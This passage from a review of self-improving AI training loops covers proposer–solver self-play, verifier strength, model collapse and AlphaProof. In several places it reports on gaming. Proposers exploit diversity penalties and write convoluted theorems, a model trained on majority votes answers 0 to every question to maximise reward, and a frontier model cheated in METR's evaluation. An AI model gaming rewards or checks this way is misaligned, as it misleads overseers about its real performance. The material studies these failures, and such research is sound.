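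For the first two kinds, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The loop keeps the problem only if the program runs without an error, uses no software packages from a list of risky ones and gives the same output twice. The stored answer is then correct even if the proposer couldn't have worked it out. For example, a program might multiply two whole numbers greater than 1, with 89 and 97 as the input. Running it is easy, but a solver that sees only the program and the output, 8,633, has to find the factors. A model can therefore set problems that it can't yet solve reliably.

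Zhao and colleagues started from pretrained Qwen2.5 models. The only example problem they supplied was a function that returns its input unchanged. They then tested the trained models on standard coding and maths benchmarks:

| Model and training | Coding | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
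| The same model after Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| The same model trained on 57,000 curated maths problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The coder version beat the best earlier model trained on human-curated problems by 1.8 points on average, which is the paper's main claim. But that earlier model (last row) started from the general model. When Absolute Zero started from the same general model, it finished 1.8 points behind. Coming that close to matching curated data is still impressive for a system that wrote all its own problems.

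The gain in maths is more surprising, since Absolute Zero trained only on code. Six comparison models trained on curated coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in maths, but four of them started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 37.0, so they had less room to improve. The two that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, against 15.2 for Absolute Zero. The transfer looks real, but it may be mostly sharpening, since the instruction-tuned model's score shows that a Qwen2.5 model of this size could reach a similar level through ordinary training.

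### R-Zero's rise and fall

R-Zero writes maths questions in ordinary language, so it cannot run them in Python to get the answers. Instead, the solver answers each question several times, and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. If s is the share of attempts that give this answer, the proposer's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, minus a penalty for questions whose wording resembles others in the same batch.

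In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran this loop for five rounds. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. With the 8-billion-parameter version, it rose from 49.2 to 54.7, then slipped to 53.1. Li and colleagues were promoting a replacement for R-Zero, but Wang, Li and colleagues also saw accuracy peak early and then decline when they ran R-Zero for 15 rounds.

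The proposer had learned to keep the penalty low while repeating itself. The penalty compared questions only within one batch, so the proposer could reuse questions from earlier rounds without being penalized. It also compared only the wording. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits needs the same algebra as one about cars and wheels, but the two share few words. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three most similar earlier ones. The share judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84% during R-Zero's run, even as the penalty fell.

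R-Diverse changes the loop in three ways:

- It stores questions from all earlier rounds and penalises new ones that resemble them.
- It has another model translate each question into a short program and compares the programs, so that two questions count as similar if they need the same method.
- It mixes old questions into each round's training set, to limit forgetting.

With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. Without the penalty for resembling earlier questions and the replay of old ones, it reached 49.6. Measuring resemblance by wording instead of by programs gave 50.5.

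R-Diverse did not show that the loop could continue indefinitely. In its last round, GPT-4o still judged 53% of the new questions to be repeats. The questions also became harder only slowly, and after five rounds most were still near the base model's starting level. The untrained base model solved 47.5% of a sample from the first round and 39% of a sample from the fifth.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

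In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave the proposer 3,323 target maths problems to work towards, ranging from school to undergraduate level, and tested how many a loop could eventually solve. The problems are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The researchers had removed problems that earlier provers solved easily, along with many that seemed impossible to prove.

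All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning on Lean proofs. The solver writes proofs. The proposer, which the paper calls the Conjecturer, looks at a target problem that the solver has never solved and writes a simpler theorem that should help with it. The Guide grades that theorem. Each round then has three steps:

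1. The proposer writes one new theorem for every unsolved target.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, and the proposer trains on a reward for its theorems.

The solver does not train on any problem that it solved more than half the time in that round, which concentrates training on the harder ones. The Guide is not trained.

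The proposer's reward is the product of two scores. The first is 1 − s, where s is the share of the eight attempts that succeeded. It drops to zero if every attempt failed or if s is among the top 30% of the batch. The second comes from the Guide, which rates the theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has unnecessary assumptions (1 if so, 0 if not). The score is

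relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − unnecessary assumptions)

with a minimum of zero, and it is always zero if complexity is 3 or 4. Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity, with no unnecessary assumptions. Unless the theorem is among the batch's easiest, its reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. If its conclusion were a tangle of unrelated alternatives, the reward would be zero, however well the difficulty suited the solver. The proposer then trains on these rewards after rescaling them within each batch.

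Bailey and colleagues ran this loop for over 200 rounds, far longer than most earlier work, and compared it with a baseline of reinforcement learning on the target problems alone. They fitted S-shaped curves to the share of targets solved at least once, much as Khatri and colleagues had done for average success. The loop's fitted ceiling was 7% higher than the baseline's, though they don't say whether this is a relative increase or percentage points. The loop passed the baseline's fitted ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

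The baseline never solved 1,346 of the targets, and the loop solved almost 10% of these, or about 130 problems (4% of the full set). The baseline's score on this group is zero by definition, because Bailey and colleagues selected the problems it had failed. The loop also had 8 million attempts in total, while the baseline had 4 million. A second baseline run might have solved some of the 1,346 too, so the new theorems probably helped by a few percentage points.

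The loop's fitted ceiling of 67.1% is an extrapolation beyond its actual results. By the end, it had solved at most about 63.5% of the targets, even assuming it solved everything that the baseline did.

After 200 rounds, the loop had solved more targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost 100 times larger, did with four attempts per target. But by then the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes. The result shows that more computation can make up for a model's smaller size on a known list of problems, but the comparison used no new problems, so it doesn't establish that the small model had become the better prover.

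### Hard problems that teach nothing

Bailey and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. In one run, they showed the proposer no targets and rewarded it only for difficulty. It produced many hard but solvable theorems, yet the solver did no better on the targets than with plain reinforcement learning.

In another run, the proposer saw the targets but had no Guide. After about 4 million attempts, it began to write far more theorems that the solver could learn from, but most were junk. Over 80% of their conclusions joined several statements with "or", compared with less than 10% among the targets, and they grew to nearly ten times the length. A statement of the form "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true. Adding parts can make a theorem confusing enough to have the right success rate without making it more useful.

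The Guide raised the fitted ceiling modestly, from 65.5% to 67.1%. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied by about 1.1 points, and they advise caution about smaller differences. The 1.6-point gap is only slightly larger than that, and about the same as the change in the ceiling when they left out the last 30% of the data. However, the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training, which is firmer evidence that the Guide helps than the extrapolated ceilings are.

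The Guide also relies on human judgement. Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a long trial, read the theorems, identified their flaws and changed the Guide's instructions so that the model would penalise those flaws.

A simpler way to stop the proposer from degenerating is not to train it. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, used a fixed proposer. In Bailey and colleagues' test, a frozen proposer beat plain reinforcement learning but did worse than a trained one, even when the trained one had no Guide. The solver soon learned to prove most of what the frozen proposer could write, leaving fewer and fewer useful theorems.

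The solver can also cause the failure. Bailey and colleagues tried training it with CISPO, a relative of GRPO that had reached a high ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. The solver's outputs quickly lost variety, so its eight attempts at a theorem tended to succeed or fail together. Success rates bunched at 0 and 1, where the proposer gets no reward, and the proposer stopped learning. The fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without a proposer. A proposer rewarded for middling difficulty therefore depends on a solver whose attempts still vary somewhat in outcome.

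### Learnable information

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026; a different Liu from the one behind BroRL) offer a general explanation for these failures in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round's data contain more structure that the model can learn, and that more data or harder data don't necessarily provide this.

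Their definition starts from compression. Let X be the data and P a model that predicts them. To send the data to someone else, you could send the model and then correct its errors, which takes a total of

|P| + the average of log(1/P(X))

bits, where |P| is the length of the model's description. Now choose the P that makes this total smallest, among all models within a set number of parameters and a set amount of computation. The first term is then the learnable information, also called epiplexity, and the second is whatever still looks random to a learner of that size.

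A dataset can contain structure that a model can learn and reuse, and randomness that it can't predict. A million zeros have almost none of either. A million coin flips have a lot of randomness but almost nothing to learn, while a collection of expert chess games has a great deal of reusable structure. The split also depends on the model, because the digits of π look random to a model that can't compute them, but one that can compute them can predict every digit.

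R-Zero's repeated questions resemble the zeros, because the solver had already learned what it could from them. The long "or" theorems are closer to the coin flips, because they are hard but offer little worth learning. A success rate can rule out problems that are far too easy or too hard, but it can't show whether the remaining problems are difficult in a useful way.

Liu and colleagues propose three requirements for a lasting loop. The proposer and verifier must improve along with the solver, the model's capacity must grow, and new information must come in from outside. They argue that outside information is necessary because proposing, solving and checking all transform the same pretrained weights, which hold a finite amount of information.

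That argument is weaker than it sounds, because knowing that a source is finite isn't enough to predict how soon a loop will stall. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet AlphaGo Zero learned superhuman play from them, because computation can reveal structure that a limited learner could not see at first. Liu and colleagues' own definition allows for this. A finite source does mean that a closed loop cannot discover facts that neither its weights nor its rules contain, such as the result of an experiment nobody has run.

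### Starting from random weights

All the language-model loops so far began with a pretrained model, so "zero data" in their titles means that people supplied no new problems. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), mostly at Tel Aviv University and Stanford, tested the idea more literally in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* by starting both networks from random weights.

The generator writes short programs in a language whose eight basic instructions can in principle express any computation. Running a program produces a sequence of bytes, and the learner trains to predict each byte from the ones before it. Every string of instructions is a valid program, and the next byte is always known, so the loop needs no separate verifier.

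Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that are hard to predict. But a program can make its output as hard as it likes by adding random bytes. They chose instead a reward based on how the learner has been changing:

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_half − θ_now)⟩|

Here ∇L(y) is the gradient of the learner's error on a program's output y, which shows how the learner's weights would have to change to predict that output better. θ_now is the learner's current weights and θ_half its weights halfway through training so far. P rescales each weight according to the optimiser's step size, and the angle brackets measure how closely the change that would improve the prediction lines up with the change between θ_half and θ_now. The gradient is close to zero for a sequence the learner has already mastered, and it should point in an unrelated direction if the sequence is noise.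 The reward is highest for sequences that are still hard but draw on the kind of structure the learner has been picking up. The researchers chose this formula after trying several others in small experiments.

The researchers then measured how well the learner predicted real text, images, speech, music, code and DNA, without training it on any of them. Its error fell predictably as training compute increased. A learner trained on programs drawn from a fixed random distribution improved much more slowly, so the gains came partly from the generator's choices and not only from the variety of possible programs. The loop also generated well-known mathematical sequences. Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* lists the Fibonacci numbers among them, and reports that this training helped a model learn faster from real data afterwards.

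Real data did play a small part, because the researchers used the learner's error on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. They also report that error fell at a rate comparable to training directly on real data, but that doesn't mean it reached a comparable level. A model that has never seen English may learn that sequences repeat and nest, but not which words exist. The experiment used small models, and its result is best understood as evidence that some general skill at prediction can come from computation alone.

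### Targets, outside material and capacity

Bailey and colleagues' experiments provide the best evidence for what sustains a long run. Without a Guide, a proposer did clearly better than plain reinforcement learning when it was shown the targets, and gave no benefit when it wasn't. The fixed targets therefore did more than the Guide to make the proposer useful. They gave it a standard that didn't shift with the solver's success rate. But people had supplied those 3,323 targets, and the model wrote only the intermediate problems.

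The case for using outside material is plausible but less well tested. Bailey and colleagues list several loops that base their problems on real data, including SPICE (self-play in corpus environments), which draws on a collection of documents, and anchored self-play for code repair. A document can supply both facts that the model lacks and an answer to check against. Existing software could be used similarly, with one role breaking working code, the other repairing it, and the software's own tests checking the repair. This would avoid the task that agents failed at in *AutoDataBench*, which was to build a new problem and its verifier together.

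*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies proposer–solver training to agents that search for information, and reports that these agents match or beat strong agents trained on curated questions. It attributes the weakness of earlier loops on open-domain questions partly to a lack of varied data and tools. However, matching a baseline does not show that outside material prevents a plateau. That would require evidence that the agents keep improving for longer.

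Larger models seem to plateau later. Absolute Zero raised the average score of coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tasks like those in training, the smallest appeared to level off after about 200 steps while the other two continued to improve. In R-Zero, the larger model later lost 1.6 of the 5.5 points it had gained, while the smaller one lost nearly all of its gain. But these experiments compared separate models of fixed size. KataGo's developers enlarged their model during a run, and none of these experiments did, so the claim that increasing a language model's capacity would keep it improving in such a loop is still untested.

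Cowsik and colleagues' loop is the main exception to the need for targets, since it improved steadily without any. But it started from random weights, with almost everything still to learn. A pretrained model has already learned most of the simple patterns, so its proposer has to find much rarer ones.

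## What happens when the check on the data is weak or comes from the model itself?

The loops that lasted longest relied on a check that the model could not influence, such as the rules of Go or a program that verifies proofs. Some critics doubt that even this is enough, because they think a model cannot learn anything new from its own output. Their objection rests on a theorem whose conditions many loops don't meet.

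### The data-processing inequality

The mutual information I(M; X) is the number of bits that X reveals about M. Suppose someone computes Y from X alone, without looking at M again. The data-processing inequality states that

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

In the objection, M is the world, X is a trained model, and Y is a successor trained only on text that X wrote. Processing can lose information about M but never add any.

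For example, suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes, and it gets 70% of each kind right. Each of its answers carries about 0.12 bits of information about the correct one. A successor that learns only from those answers gets at most that much per question, whereas an answer key would provide a full bit.

When a verifier checks the training data, the data depend on its verdicts as well as on the model. The essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* points out that even if a model's average output is useless, an output picked from 1,024 samples can be informative, because the selection can add as much as 10 bits. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, and less when the outcome is predictable. It carries 0.47 bits if the model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.08 bits if it succeeds 1% of the time, so training gains little from each attempt at a hard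 problem.

The inequality also ignores computation. AlphaGo Zero used computation to turn a page of rules into superhuman play, and language models can benefit from it too. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, yet a language model trained on Stockfish's games can play fast chess quite well without search. In the essay's terms, the model has absorbed computation rather than information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes this idea precise with epiplexity, a measure of learnable information.

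### When is degeneration inevitable?

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, argues that a fully autonomous self-training system must degenerate. Each generation in Zenil's analysis learns to imitate a mixture

P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q

where P is the true distribution of the data, Q is the current model's output, and α is the share of outside signal. If α shrinks to zero, two things go wrong. Finite samples miss rare outputs, so the models lose variety. Each round also adds a small random error, and nothing pulls the next model back towards P.

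A small but constant outside share is enough to prevent the drift. Suppose each round adds an error with variance σ² to the model's average output. After 100 rounds with no outside signal, the accumulated variance is 100σ². With a constant outside share of α = 0.1, it never exceeds about 5.3σ². Zenil also proves that an idealised model with unlimited capacity converges to P if α stays above some positive minimum.

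The outside share includes more than human data. Zenil counts simulator results and outputs that an external verifier has approved, so a loop can train entirely on text that the model wrote and still have plenty of outside signal. Most of the well-known loops do:

| Loop | What decides which data are good | Does the outside signal vanish? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered training on generated text | Nothing | Yes |
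| R-Zero | The model's own most common answer | Yes |
| ReST on translation | A learned reward model | No, but the signal is imperfect |
| STaR, ReST-EM, R1-Zero | Known answers or unit tests | No |
| Absolute Zero | Running the program | No |
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | The rules of the game | No |

A system can improve itself without people and still rely on outside checks. AlphaZero needed no human help during training, but the rules of the game still determined who won. The definition of self-improvement used by Yang and colleagues allows for such systems, whereas Zenil assumes that a system able to improve itself without people would have an α close to zero.

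Zenil claims that adequate checks don't exist outside games and formal mathematics, and that learned verifiers would suffer the same collapse. The theorem on lost variety doesn't establish this, because it concerns a model that retrains on its own samples, and a frozen reward model isn't retrained. A frozen reward model can still fail if the model being trained learns to exploit its mistakes, but how soon that happens depends on the reward model's quality and has to be measured.

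Zenil's framework also measures success by closeness to P. If P is human data, even the favourable theorem describes a model that comes to match people. The framework cannot represent a program that surpasses its examples, as AlphaGo Zero did.

### Model collapse in OLMo-2

In model collapse, models trained on generated text progressively lose rare outputs and drift away from real data. Studies that report it have mostly used small models and unselected text. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also affects more capable models, using OLMo-2, an open model family whose training data are public. In each round, the model generated a billion tokens, starting from 0, 3 or 64 tokens of real text, and then trained on the result.

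| Model | Average on six benchmarks, before | After three rounds | Perplexity, before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 59.9 | 58.4–59.0 | 11.0 | 11.8–12.0 |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion parameters | 65.3 | 63.1–63.6 | 9.6 | 10.1–10.2 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, here its original training corpus, so lower is better. Nakamura and colleagues call these results model collapse, but a loss of one or two points is far from the degenerate state in Zenil's theorems. Three rounds of unfiltered training caused a mild decline in this experiment, and nobody knows whether more rounds would have led to collapse.

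The generated text seems to be the cause. When Nakamura and colleagues trained on a billion tokens of real, curated text instead, the smaller model rose to 60.6 and the larger one stayed at 65.3. They also tested a filter by having the smaller model generate three times as much text and keeping the most predictable, least predictable or middle third, as measured by the model's own probabilities. The best of these versions only matched the starting score of 59.9. This fits the data-processing inequality, because the filter added no outside information.

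Rare facts could disappear because a sample can miss them. A fact that appears once per sample on average has a 37% chance of being missing from any given sample. If each new model reproduced the frequencies in its sample exactly, about 63% of such facts would be gone after three rounds. OLMo-2 lost much less, partly because each round continued from the existing weights. When no real text was used as a prompt, the smaller model's largest drop was from 29.0 to 26.0 on Natural Questions, a trivia test.

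Lower quality may matter more than lost variety, though. Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the variety of the generated text and the model's scores, and they blame the text's lower quality instead. GPT-4o compared the smaller model's unprompted text with text from that model's original corpus, and rated the original better in 86% of pairs in the first round and 98% in the third.

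### The arithmetic of a weak check

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The verifier accepts every right answer, but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

With f at 5%, as in the 16-attempt example, the share is nearly a third when the model succeeds 10% of the time, and it rises quickly on harder problems:

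| Model's success rate | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

Weak checks therefore fail first on hard problems. To keep wrong answers below 10% of the training data when the model succeeds 1% of the time, the verifier can accept only about one in every 900 wrong answers.

Even so, filtering has raised the share of right answers from 1% to 17%. Whether further rounds help depends on why the verifier makes mistakes. If its mistakes are random, every round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 20. A model that learned to reproduce the accepted answers perfectly would give the right answer 17% of the time after one round, 80% after two and 99% after three.

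But if the verifier accepts the same wrong answers every time, then after the first round the model produces only answers that pass, and 83% of them are wrong. More rounds don't change this, because the filter no longer removes anything. A consistent bias is therefore much more damaging than random noise. A model that grades its own work is likely to have such a bias, since the misunderstanding behind a wrong answer can also affect the grade.

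### When a model grades its own answers

Self-rewarding language models (Yuan et al., 2024) score their own answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang et al., 2024) measures how much such scores can help. It defines the generation–verification gap as the accuracy of a model's answers after filtering or reweighting them by the model's own scores, minus their accuracy before. If the gap is zero, the scores provide no useful training signal.

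Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had the models judge each answer once. The size of the gap varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Qwen-2, 7 billion parameters | 29.1% | At most 0.8 points |
| Trivia | Qwen-2, 72 billion parameters | 41.5% | At most 0.3 points |
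| 4×4 sudoku | Qwen-2, 7 billion parameters | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 4×4 sudoku | Qwen-2, 72 billion parameters | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

The trivia result makes sense because recognising a fact requires much the same knowledge as recalling it. The Sudoku result is more surprising, because checking a completed grid is easy in principle, yet the smaller models couldn't do it reliably. So an easily checked task helps a loop only if the model has learned to check it.

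On maths problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing from scoring their own answers. With some ways of asking for a judgement, the relative gap (the gain as a share of the room for improvement) rose steadily with pretraining compute. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may judge their own work better.

But the gains did not last longer in larger models. Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on school maths problems with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. Coverage also shrank, possibly because the models did not recognise rare correct answers. Some of the first-round improvement in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models came only from learning the required answer format.

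The models graded generously, each giving 10 out of 10 more often than any other score. Combining different ways of judging helped somewhat. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap was 5.3 points when the model was asked whether an answer was correct, and 2.8 when it was asked for reasoning and a score. Keeping only the answers that passed both tests gave a gap of 7.7, which suggests that the two methods made partly different mistakes.

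Using a separate verifier doesn't remove the limit either. When Song and colleagues held the verifier fixed, the gap shrank as the model writing the answers got better, because its remaining mistakes were harder to detect. A loop with a fixed verifier may therefore lose its training signal as the model improves. Stronger verifiers produced larger gaps, so the verifier may have to improve along with the model.

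### Majority votes and the answer zero

A model can also mark its answers without judging them, by rewarding those that match the most common one, as R-Zero does. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 answers to each of 16 problems per step. They tested it on separate competition problems and compared it with the same model trained on true answers.

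Training on the votes worked well at first. It roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on all three training sets, and on two of them the model's best scores matched those from training on true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of what training on true answers eventually reached, then fell sharply. At 16 problems a step, the model was only 37% to 55% of the way through its first pass when accuracy peaked, so repeated problems can't explain the decline.

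The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same on an unrelated question about a spinning wheel, and both answers received full reward.

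Like sharpening, voting can entrench a wrong answer to a single question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a voting-based reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. This alone wouldn't make the model give the same answer to every question.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- Stop training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding out 1% of DAPO was enough.
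- Take the votes once from the original model and keep them fixed.
- Train only on the easiest third of the problems, which can be the ones where the original model's answers agree most often.

Fixed votes help because the target differs from question to question, so a model that always gives the same answer gets almost no reward. They performed about as well as votes that were updated during training, which suggests that updating them added little. But fixed votes also remove the feedback that was supposed to make gains compound, because the marks no longer improve as the model does.

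After three passes through the easy problems, however, the model had not collapsed, and it performed about as well as one trained on true answers to the full set. This agrees with the error arithmetic, because the vote is most reliable on easy problems. The result does not show how a loop could move on to problems where the most common answer is usually wrong.

Newer methods are designed to detect that situation. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers begin to disappear from the votes, and Co-Rewarding, which also checks for agreement across related questions and uses a slowly updated teacher. These safeguards reduce the risk, but the survey notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

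### Are better verifiers enough?

A reliable outside check doesn't guarantee a stable loop. In Lin's experiments, a program marked the code, yet the models improved and then declined, which Lin attributes to continued training on a narrow set of problems. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point didn't help. In one comparison of three successive 50-step runs, models with a constant penalty finished at 7%, 10% and 8%, and those without it finished at 6%, 75% and 22%.

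Stopping early was more effective. When Lin resumed training from the peak of the longest run, the model was still at 81% after 20 more steps, whereas it ended at zero when training resumed from a point after the collapse. In chains of ten short runs, a rule that stopped each run near its peak gave a final average of 22.2%, compared with 11.8% without the rule. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and only three chains used the rule.

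There is also evidence that learned verifiers can do better than Zenil expects. Shafayat and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sun and colleagues on MATH, whose problems are graded by difficulty from level 1 to 5. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model to score reasoning steps on problems from levels 1 to 3, and training with it enabled language models to solve problems from levels 4 and 5. A learned verifier can therefore remain useful on problems harder than those it learned from, at least over a modest range within one subject. The experiment doesn't show how far this extends, or whether the verifier would remain reliable over a long training run in which the model keeps finding its weaknesses.

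More capable models may also be better at finding those weaknesses. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR could examine how the model had passed, but a training loop that used only the automatic score would turn successful cheating into an example for the next model to imitate.

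## How far have the loops gone in mathematics and algorithm design?

Chen and colleagues report that loops with stronger checks have shown stronger self-improvement. They rank formal proof checkers as the strongest check and a model's assessment of itself as the weakest. Mathematics and algorithm design fall somewhere between board games and open research, because their checks are almost as firm as the rules of Go, but there is no limit to the theorems one could try to prove or the programs one could write.

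### Eighty million problems from one million

A theorem prover needs a supply of statements to prove, whereas a Go program can start every game from the same empty board and reach other positions through self-play. People have written far more maths problems in ordinary language than in Lean, the proof-checking language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind made up for the shortage of Lean problems for its theorem prover, AlphaProof.

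Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean, and DeepMind used these translations to train a version of its Gemini language model as a translator. The translator improved through a loop similar to STaR. It translated problems that already had a correct Lean version, and AlphaProof, running with little compute, tried to prove that the new translation was equivalent to the existing one. DeepMind added the translations that were proved equivalent to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples. Over the whole project, the translator turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, including many versions of the same problem.

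On a sample of 50 olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right only 60% of the time. A mistranslated problem can still be used for training, because it is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the proof against the statement as written.

AlphaProof builds a proof from tactics, which are short commands that transform what remains to be proved. Its network has 3 billion parameters and first trained on code, mathematical text and about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Given the current state of a proof, the network suggests tactics and predicts how many more steps are needed. A tree search adapted from AlphaZero uses both. If the prediction is T steps, the search values that state at γ^(T−1), where γ is less than 1, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the search favours the part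 it rates hardest, because the proof fails unless every part is proved.

For each training task, a scheduler picks a statement and decides at random whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it. The scheduler favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, and it allows more search on those AlphaProof has failed to solve. The network learns from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts, not from failed attempts. Human-written proofs still make up a tenth of each training batch.

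Learning to solve the problems at this stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, less than the roughly 100,000 needed to translate them. By the end, AlphaProof had proved or disproved all but a fraction of the 80 million statements, so further training on the same set would presumably have taught it less and less.

### Hundreds of thousands of variants of one problem

When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can build a new training set around that problem. Gemini writes variants of it, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, guided by examples from a curated set of 791. A program adds more by systematically changing the assumptions or the goal. The most promising variants seed further ones for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then specialises in the original problem by training on it and its variants, using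 the same loop as before.

Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, and 189 from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. Experts had translated the problems by hand.

| Method and average compute per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
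| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Going from the first row to the last takes 360,000 times as much computation and raises the share of IMO problems solved by 25 percentage points. That is between four and five points for each tenfold increase, so the computation needed for search is a serious limit on solving much harder problems.

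DeepMind froze AlphaProof before the 2024 IMO, and experts then translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean. Some required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates on one problem and 98% on another, but only 7% on a third. It solved all three algebra and number theory problems after training for two to three days on variants of each. Only five contestants solved the hardest of the three.

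AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since reached gold-medal level.

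With training on variants, AlphaProof solved over 70% of past IMO problems in algebra and number theory but only 20% in combinatorics. The translator also did worst in combinatorics, getting a third of its first attempts right, and human experts tried for a day to translate one of the 2024 problems and failed. Combinatorics problems may be harder to prove, but poor translations would also have left AlphaProof with fewer useful ones to learn from, so a shortage of training data may explain part of the gap.

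Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research also involves building new theories. Lean can check a proof about a new concept but not whether the concept was worth inventing.

### Theorems from random figures

Lean's library covered so little olympiad geometry that many of the problems could not even be stated in it. AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, introduced, uses a narrower language made for plane geometry. It also needed no human problems for training, because a program generated the theorems along with their proofs:

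1. Construct a random geometric figure.
2. Run a deduction engine that derives every fact it can about the figure.
3. Choose one of those facts and trace back through the derivation to find which parts of the figure its proof needs.
4. If the proof needs points that the theorem itself doesn't mention, treat them as additions that a prover would have to think of.

Adding a point to a figure can make a theorem easier to prove. For example, a proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles can use the midpoint of the third side. Nearly a billion random figures yielded 100 million different theorems, and about 9% of the proofs needed extra points. A language model learned from these proofs to suggest points, and the deduction engine did the rest of each proof.

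AlphaGeometry's deduction engine produced all the training data before training began. The model's own output did not go back into the training set, so the system wasn't a loop, although it is often grouped with self-improving systems. It is evidence that a program can replace human proofs as a source of data, but not that gains compound when a model trains on its own output.

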